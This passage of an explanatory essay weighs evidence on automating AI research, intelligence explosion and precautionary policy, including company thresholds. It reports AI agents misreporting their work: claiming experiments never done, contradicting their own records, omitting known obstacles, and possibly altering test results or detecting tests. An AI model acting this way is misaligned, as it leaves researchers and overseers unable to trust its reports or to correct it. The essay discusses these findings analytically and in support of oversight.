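Two papers are a small sample. The team's colleagues had put the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a "weak accept" at 30% (the median estimate), and an agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row about half the time. The low grades are more informative than the number of failures, since neither paper came close to a weak accept. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The team also disclosed that some of its core members were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is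 imminent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the choice of model or software explained the result. This agent did better by using a real dataset in which the data had changed. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had too little left to test its preferred solution properly. The team judged that it made no new contribution either.

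### Newer models and larger tests

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of agents three months later. Ten scientists, most with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to existing papers and listed the conditions each study had to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 with no time limit, and the software restarted them up to five times if they stopped before finishing.

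None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave figures that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed it.

The standard was strict, because missing a single condition meant failing. Most of the problems also came from fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing rather than AI. The rise from six passes to 11 between the two OpenAI models suggests rapid improvement, but GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have been lenient with its own papers. The agents' behavior is better evidence than the scores. Lee and colleagues found that agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely abandoned a failing approach, and took on a smaller task than the scientist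 had intended. Kirgis and colleagues had found much the same with older models.

A third experiment gave agents more freedom. Nearly a thousand of them wrote 936 studies in 12 weeks and reviewed one another's work, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com. People set the general directions and the budgets. Two AI judges then compared 202 of the studies with recent papers by people, without knowing which were which:

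| Average score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Support for the conclusions | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

By these figures, the agents were already more careful than people and only slightly less original. But they often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests, and people had to sort through the output to find the results that mattered. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions within a broad area. AI reviewers rated the five resulting papers as roughly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and scored them low on novelty.

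All these tests suggest that agents are worst at deciding what is worth doing, but the results differ on how far agents lag behind people. AI judges scored agents less than half a point below people on novelty, whereas human graders judged two agent-written papers unfit to publish. The human verdicts deserve more weight because AI judges may be too generous to AI-written work. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewers mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.

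### Work without a clear score

One explanation for AI systems' weak research taste is that companies train them most effectively on tasks with checkable answers, and no computer can quickly check whether a research direction was worth a year of a team's time. If AI systems improve mainly where success is easy to measure, rapid progress in engineering is weak evidence of when they will acquire research taste.

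Kirgis and colleagues suggest a way around this. Their AI reviewers were better at identifying the flaws in a paper than the agents were at fixing them. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, companies can train agents to produce work the reviewers approve of. But the experiment included only bad papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have appeared just as capable. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with good papers written by people.

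There is also some evidence that AI systems can judge research ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite research in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than experts which ideas would work. This skill is useful, especially when experiments are expensive, but the agents in the two-paper test lacked a broader one. They had good ideas at the start and needed to come up with new ones after those failed.

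Another reply is that AI companies may not need much open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on such research and how much comes from improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents with mediocre taste could still speed up progress greatly. That would fall short of full automation because someone would still have to decide which scores to improve and notice when a better score no longer meant a better model.

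### When one part of the work stays slow

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to eight, and the other 20 stay as they were. The project now takes 28 hours, so it is about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, which is five times faster than before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speedup for different shares of the work:

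| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Making AI even faster then adds little, because the other 20% takes as long as before, but extending AI's share to 95% nearly doubles the overall speed. People who expect slow progress think the last few per cent will be the hardest to automate, while those who expect fast progress think a company whose research is already 3.6 times faster will soon automate them.

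The calculation assumes a fixed mix of work, but when one kind of work becomes faster and easier, people do more of it and less of other kinds. A researcher who once spent a week deciding which of ten experiments to code might now have an agent code all ten and run a small version of each, which replaces some of the researcher's slow deliberation with machine work.

On average, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI has not sped up their other work, and that they divide their time sensibly. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, their code output could at most have doubled, even if coding took no time at all. An eightfold rise therefore implies either that they have reorganised their work or that much of the extra code is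 worth little.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero means fixed proportions, and higher values mean easier replacement. For each value, a standard model gives the coding speed that would produce eight times as much code, and the resulting uplift:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed | Share of time now spent on code | Uplift |
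|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (replacement is hard) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (replacement is easy) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly depends on the elasticity, because the amount of code is already known. If code can't easily replace other work, coding must have become extremely fast to produce that much code, which frees time for other work. If it easily can, a smaller gain in speed is enough, because people move most of their time into coding. The uplift in every row is above 2, the maximum under fixed proportions.

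The estimate depends on how useful the extra code is. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, and half of what remains is for tools and charts that nobody much needed, the eightfold rise becomes a twofold one. With an elasticity of 1, the uplift is then only 1.4.

Reorganising the work could let research speed up more than fivefold even if a fifth of the work stays at its old speed. It does less to address doubts about full automation, because people still do the part that AI cannot. Participants at the Georgetown workshop that produced CSET's report described a scenario in which, as AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress depends on new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research could then become very fast without ever becoming fully automated.

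### Chips, training runs and data

If AI systems could do everything a top researcher does, labour would suddenly be abundant. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that these systems would cost about as much to run as current ones.

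The supply of chips for experiments would not grow as fast as the number of artificial researchers. If a company went from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million artificial ones with the same chips, each would have one ten-thousandth as much computing power to test ideas. Most would be waiting for a turn or working on problems that need no experiments, so the company's research output would grow far less than its workforce.

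A chip shortage would delay full automation mainly by making good judgment about which experiments to run more valuable. A company that can run only a few large experiments will keep paying people to choose them as long as people choose better than AI systems do. The shortage alone would not preserve work for people, because AI systems can wait for experiments as well as people can.

Long training runs are another limit that extra researchers cannot easily remove. The largest runs can take three months or more. Suppose a company takes a year to produce a new model generation, with nine months for research and three for training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle falls to just under four months, about three times as fast as before. The cycle cannot fall below three months unless training also becomes shorter.

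Companies can shorten the delay caused by long training runs. They can keep improving an existing model with further training and better tools, and they can use more efficient methods to train an equally capable model with less computation. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how much these workarounds can help, and that there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

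A shortage of training data could also delay automation. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress, and people will find it hard to write useful examples for systems that know more than they do. The usual reply is that models can learn from their own attempts when a computer can check the results, and can help create the exercises. At the Georgetown workshop, one company employee described using internal AI tools to build about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone.

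A shortage of data is less likely to delay automation in AI research than in most other fields, because AI experiments run on computers. In biology, for example, tests are slower and more expensive. But these substitutes for human data work best when success is easy to check, so they leave the problem of research taste largely unsolved.

### A decision to slow down

People could also choose to delay automation. Christiano's odds of superintelligence within a year and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 both assume that nobody does.

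The effect of a slowdown would depend on what companies or governments restricted. A limit on how quickly capabilities may increase would delay capable systems. A rule that a person must approve every large training run would keep people involved in the research even after their involvement had stopped improving it, but would not delay capable systems. Companies can also restrict what a particular model does. Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model. That restriction limits what outsiders can do with the model, and does not show that Anthropic was slowing its own work.

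Competition is the main reason to doubt that a slowdown would last. Participants in the Georgetown workshop expected competition to push companies to automate as fast as they could, even if the companies saw the effects as undesirable. If only one company stopped, it would delay its own research while its rivals continued. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to check whether everyone is following an agreement on the pace of progress.

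### Automation without an explosion

Even if AI systems take over all AI research, progress may not speed up for long. New ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Better software can therefore drive an intelligence explosion only if the automated workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

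Economists describe this balance with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. Once research is fully automated, better software also means more or better artificial researchers, so each doubling of quality doubles research effort. If *r* is above 1, the extra effort more than makes up for the problems getting harder, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

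Chan and colleagues use a common economic model in which the speed of improvement depends on software quality *A* and research labour *E*:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra researchers add, given that they may duplicate one another's work. The larger *β* is, the faster new ideas become hard to find. The returns to research effort are *λ*/*β*. Under full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

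Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, according to work by Ho and Whitfill that Chan and colleagues cite. The averages are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, which means that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. The table follows nine doublings from that starting point, a 512-fold improvement, and adds two less favourable cases for comparison:

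| Returns to research effort | First three doublings | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (*λ* = 0.8, *β* = 1) | 4.5, 5.2 and 5.9 months | about 6 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months each | about 3 years and 5 months |
| 1.4 (the average estimates) | 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months | about 1 year and 5 months |

In the last row, progress ends up more than ten times as fast as it began, so a year of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks. In the first row, progress ends up much slower than it began, even though AI systems do all the research in both cases.

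We can't yet tell from the evidence which row is closest. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval around *r* extends below 1, and for one of them it runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which could make *r* too low. Nobody has tested these models at growth rates close to the ones they now predict. Taken literally, the models can imply infinite progress in a finite time, so they must fail at some point.

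The most serious objection is that computing power could limit the number of useful experiments. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the computation of a company's largest training run. The chips for one such run can then support 100 experiments. More efficient training methods don't raise that number, because they improve the largest run by the same factor as the experiments, which have to keep up with it to be useful. In that case, millions of artificial researchers would share a fixed number of useful experiments, and the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion in AI progress.

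If small experiments continue to predict reliably how large models behave, the objection is much weaker. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, though Owen's interviewees knew of methods that worked only at large scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. AI companies could help settle this by publishing how the size of their useful experiments has changed as their models have grown.

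The rest of the economy may also help software advance. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model feedback between several research sectors, along with the extra money that growth makes available for research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but people disagree about whether AI will master the remaining tasks that quickly.

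*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, considers when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in staff or training compute. Drawing on that paper, Chan and colleagues write that AI does not yet raise productivity enough for this, but that the newest systems are probably getting close. Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to its own progress was still five to ten times too weak. If he is right, its strength has to double two or three more times, which could take a few years or might never happen.

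Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), attribute much of the confusion in this debate to conflicting definitions of recursive self-improvement. Under Anthropic's definition, an AI system that designs its own successor has achieved it, even if that successor takes as long to build as the last one did. Someone can therefore doubt an explosion without doubting automation. Erdil, for example, doubts that an explosion is near but still expects full automation at some point. AI could also speed up progress enormously without full automation, with a few people still choosing its goals.

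### Why the same evidence persuades both sides

The Georgetown workshop in July 2025 included people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid automation leading to extremely capable systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in important ways. CSET's January 2026 report concludes that new evidence may not settle the argument, because each side can explain results that seem to contradict its view.

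When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people expecting slow progress took this to show that the models lacked general intelligence. People expecting fast progress could answer that the models only needed better software for controlling a computer and would soon catch up. The two sides also disagreed as AI took over more research tasks. Those expecting fast progress saw each newly automated task as a way to automate the next, while those expecting slow progress thought AI was finishing the easy tasks and would soon run out of them.

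The experiment behind the two rejected papers supports both an optimistic and a sceptical view of automation, and neither is unreasonable. An optimist can point out that the agents did all of the engineering, which most of the team's colleagues had not expected, and that companies could train agents to manage their time and start again after a failure. A sceptic can reply that engineering was always the part with checkable answers, and that the agents failed as soon as they needed judgement.

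The participants proposed watching how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing them, and finally to setting the direction of research. It would strengthen the optimists' case if each step took less time than the one before, and the sceptics' case if people kept finding new work that only they can do. But CSET warns that there may be little sign of progress on the most advanced skills until shortly before full automation, so this evidence could arrive too late to be much use for forecasting.

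Making a prediction before an experiment makes the result harder to explain away. Kirgis et al. collected predictions from their colleagues before the experiment, and these proved too pessimistic about engineering. The team plans to test newer models on a larger set of papers. Optimists and sceptics could say beforehand which grades they expect and which would change their minds.

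## When does a plausible outcome call for action?

A government or company may have to decide what to do before optimists and sceptics agree. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, says that now is the time to prepare. Someone can agree with her and still think full automation within a few years is unlikely, because the decision to prepare also depends on what preparation costs and what it would prevent.

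### The break-even probability

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* if AI systems took over AI research soon. Anyone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. Anyone who doesn't has a probability *p* of suffering the loss, which comes to *p* × *L* on average. The precaution is worth its cost if:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If acting costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, the break-even probability is 1/20, or 5%. Meteorologists call this way of deciding the cost-loss model. For example, a council that can prevent £20,000 of accidents by spending £1,000 on salting the roads should salt them whenever the chance of ice is above 5%, even though a 5% chance means no ice on 19 nights out of 20.

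Someone who gives automation a 10% chance and someone who gives it a 60% chance should both take a precaution that breaks even at 5%. They would disagree about one that cost six times as much for the same benefit, because it would break even at 30%.

*L* is only the loss that the precaution prevents. If better security at an AI company had only a 50% chance of working, the averted loss would fall to 10 and the break-even probability would double to 10%. Benefits that come whether or not AI research is automated lower the break-even probability. Better security also keeps out ordinary thieves, and if that alone is worth 0.6, the net cost is 0.4 and the break-even probability is 2%.

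The figures in this table are invented, but they show why a cheap measure needs less support than a pause:

| Precaution | Cost | Loss averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report how much of their research AI does | 0.1 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Companies must improve their security | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Companies must pause for a year | 12 | 30 | 40% |

The reporting rule averts the smallest loss but has the lowest break-even probability. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has called for a rule requiring AI companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI already publishes such figures, so the rule would add little work for it.

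### Acting now or waiting

The decision is usually about when to act. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which deliberately recommends no policies.

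Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI research will be automated within a few years, and evidence due in a year will settle the question. One precaution costs 1, another costs 4, and either would avert a loss of 20.

| | Average gain from acting now | Average gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap precaution | 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 | 0.3 × (20 − 1) = 5.7 |
| Expensive precaution | 0.3 × 20 − 4 = 2 | 0.3 × (20 − 4) = 4.8 |

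If automation cannot arrive during the year of waiting, as the table assumes, waiting looks better in both cases because it avoids paying for a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. But if more than about 12% of the risk falls in that year, it is better to take the cheap precaution immediately. The threshold for the expensive precaution is 58%.

Evidence is also less useful if it is unreliable or late. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities. In October 2026, Anthropic warned potential investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of the company's prospectus and finds that, a week later, Anthropic added that this had already happened.

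A precaution also has to be ready in time. The imaginary forecaster gave full automation an 11% chance of arriving in 2029. A two-year security programme that starts in January 2027 would be ready by then, but one that starts a year later would not. If the programme would avert a loss of 20, the delay adds 11% of 20, or 2.2, to the expected loss. That is more than double the cost of the programme if it costs 1.

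Acting early is safer if the measure is easy to reverse. A reporting rule that expires after two years unless legislators renew it can waste at most two years of paperwork. A company that pauses may lose staff and customers to a rival and not get them back when the pause ends. Doing nothing can be irreversible too, since a company cannot recover a model once thieves have copied it.

### Two burdens of proof

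People who propose a pause usually have to show that automation is near, while a company that says its models pose little risk of automating research may have to show that it is not. Both would struggle to show this on the evidence available in 2026, so the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof.

The burden of proof should depend on how much a measure costs relative to the loss it would avert. Requiring its supporters to show that automation is more likely than not sets the threshold at 50%, which makes sense only if the measure costs half of that loss. If it costs 5% of the loss, it breaks even at a 5% chance of automation, and its opponents should have to show that the chance is lower than that.

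Anthropic took on the second burden in its February 2026 risk report, arguing that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a review that May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR found that the staff survey was weak, that the report overlooked the chance of acceleration before full automation, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

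METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of what had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. A regulator who required Anthropic to prove its case would therefore have rejected the February report, even though METR believed its conclusion.

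The lack of public reports is reasonable evidence about a model that outsiders have used for months, but not about one that only Anthropic's staff can use. Reviewers of unreleased models depend on what the company shows them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that even the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the report, but other readers had no chance to ask their own.

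### What the companies' thresholds require

AI companies have tried to settle some of these arguments in advance by stating when they will take further action. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner, whose article lists a bot as co-author, quotes the threshold and describes two ways to meet it.

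The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which people call "dramatic acceleration", is a doubling of the rate at which models improve. By the policy's definition, models would have to improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace, which is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

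The second route also requires progress to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it.

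Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company had committed to pausing development if it lacked the required safeguards. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

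Anthropic now plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. Its policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The April 2025 version defined High as having the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. A model could reach Critical either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

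High is therefore mainly about uplift, whereas Anthropic's second route is about acceleration. A company can have a lot of uplift with little acceleration, as the imaginary team did before it got more chips.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. The related model GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as calling Astra the first model with this rating that it had released to outsiders, which does not rule out an earlier internal model with the same rating.

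OpenAI used five tests, including finding the cause of failed experiments, writing faster programs for its chips, and reducing the time to train a small language model. thezvi thought these tests were incomplete but good enough when combined with staff's experience of using the model. Most of the tests are tasks with a clear score, so a High rating is weak evidence of whether Astra can choose a research direction.

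The system card also describes how such a model could do harm well before full automation, by altering test results or giving researchers a misleading account of an experiment. The error could then affect later models. OpenAI found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. It responded with more monitoring and stronger containment.

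### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR's November report on Anthropic began a dispute over the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing her own reading of her colleagues' report, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, as thezvi reports. Anthropic's documents had taken several positions:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
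| August | Risk report | Progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | The speed-up was at least 1.5 |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic had met the threshold |

The last two positions are compatible because the system card was about one model and the prospectus was about the company's rate of progress. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it had based its decision on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra and Anthropic therefore agreed that the company had met the threshold, but Cotra thought the evidence showed it had happened already.

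Her reading fits the policy's wording well. According to Scripps News, METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two, which is almost exactly how the policy defines a doubling. METR also attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck likely to stop it within a year. AI does not have to account for the whole doubling, so it doesn't matter that AI alone may have slightly less than doubled the pace.

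The baseline is the weakest part of the case. METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with an earlier average, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress made without significant help from AI. If that progress was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The philosopher Toby Ord gets an even lower figure of about 1.4. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a single jump in ability, and he adjusts for that jump.

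Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the redacted material. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. That does not contradict Cotra, whose claim was about November.

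Relying on expectations can let Anthropic act in time. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research that caused it, so a company that waits for them will always act late. But others cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the prospectus does not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and Anthropic had removed forecasts for future models from METR's report.

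The company said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Two days later, Zinner had found no announcement of the decision outside the prospectus. According to ETV Bharat, the report Sam McCandlish had promised on the company's pace was also due to cover where Anthropic stood against its policy and what new safety measures it was taking.

The case for better security is almost the same when progress is 1.97 times the old pace as when it is twice the old pace, and METR's uncertainty, from 1.3 to 3, is far wider than that gap. A company that needs a year to improve its security should therefore start well before its best estimate reaches the threshold of 2. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic had planned to have serious protections against theft in place by the time it reached that threshold.

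### Should uncertain forecasts drive policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on such numbers. Forecasters can calculate some probabilities from past cases or a well-tested theory. They have neither for human extinction caused by AI, so their numbers are personal judgements. Governments that restrict people's freedom owe them reasons they can check, and people can't check a forecaster's personal judgement.

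This objection seriously weakens the break-even calculation, because the averted loss usually depends on another uncertain probability. The averted loss might be 20, for example, because there is a 5% chance that automated research leads to a disaster with a loss of 400. If the true chance is 0.5%, the averted loss is only 2, and the break-even probability for a precaution costing 1 rises from 5% to 50%. Nobody has a record of forecasts that could show which probability is right.

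One reply is that the automation of research is easier to forecast than extinction because it has measured trends and intermediate steps, but these help estimate only *p*, not *L*. A better reply is that many decisions don't need a precise number. With a true chance of 0.5%, the reporting rule in the earlier table would avert a loss of 0.4 and break even at a 25% chance of automation, so people who put that chance at 30% or 60% should all support it. The pause would avert a loss of 3 at a cost of 12, so it would not be worthwhile even if automation were certain. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025).

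Large stakes can also make almost any possibility seem urgent. If the loss is a million times the cost of preventing it, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify action. Anyone who can imagine a terrible enough outcome can then demand any precaution, and no government could prepare for every such outcome. The same reasoning can support opposite policies, since a pause might prevent a catastrophe or cause one by giving a less careful developer the lead.

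We can partly answer this objection by requiring evidence of how an outcome would come about before multiplying its probability by its harm, which is what the tests of plausibility are for. We can also count the remote harms of acting as well as those of waiting. The objection is weaker against near-term automation than against stranger possibilities, since even a sceptic such as Ege Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years. It remains strong against anyone who justifies an expensive measure mainly by the size of the disaster.

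False alarms have a cost of their own. If a government prepares loudly for automation and nothing happens, people may ignore its next warning. Let *K* be the cost of this lost trust. The government pays *K* only if automation does not come, so the condition for acting becomes:

*p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*L* + *K*)

If a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, a *K* of 4 for lost trust raises the break-even probability from 5% to 21%. Lost trust can therefore matter more than the precaution's direct cost, which supporters of early action easily forget.

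How much a false alarm damages trust depends on what those who raised it said beforehand. Residents don't stop believing the council because it salted the roads on a dry night. A forecaster who gives automation a one in three chance hasn't made a mistake if it fails to arrive. Much preparation, such as better security, needs no public alarm. A government also loses trust if it gives no warning before a disaster.

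### Plans for an early or a late date

A plan is safer if it does not depend on one date. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that, until 2030, AI progress could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically, for example because AI systems speed up AI research. An immediate pause would be a serious mistake if progress slows or levels off, while rules that are only drafted from 2029 could come too late if it speeds up dramatically.

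Better security and reporting are useful on all three, and so are preparations that make a later decision quicker. If governments develop ways to check whether companies are obeying a slowdown, and give a regulator the legal power to order one, they can wait for stronger evidence before deciding. These preparations are small compared with a slowdown, and they make waiting less risky because a slowdown could then start sooner.

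OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours a similar mixture. He would keep developing more capable systems while strengthening human oversight, and coordinate a slowdown when companies need time to build confidence in their safety measures. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki also thinks voluntary policies may eventually have to become widely mandated standards. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, so going "as fast as confidence in safety allows" could one day mean stopping. Pachocki's principle does not specify who would judge that confidence, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to judge its own safety measures leniently.

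Governments could also get better evidence before they decide on anything expensive. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members of Congress to see METR's full report. They could then examine the redacted evidence without publishing it for competitors to copy.
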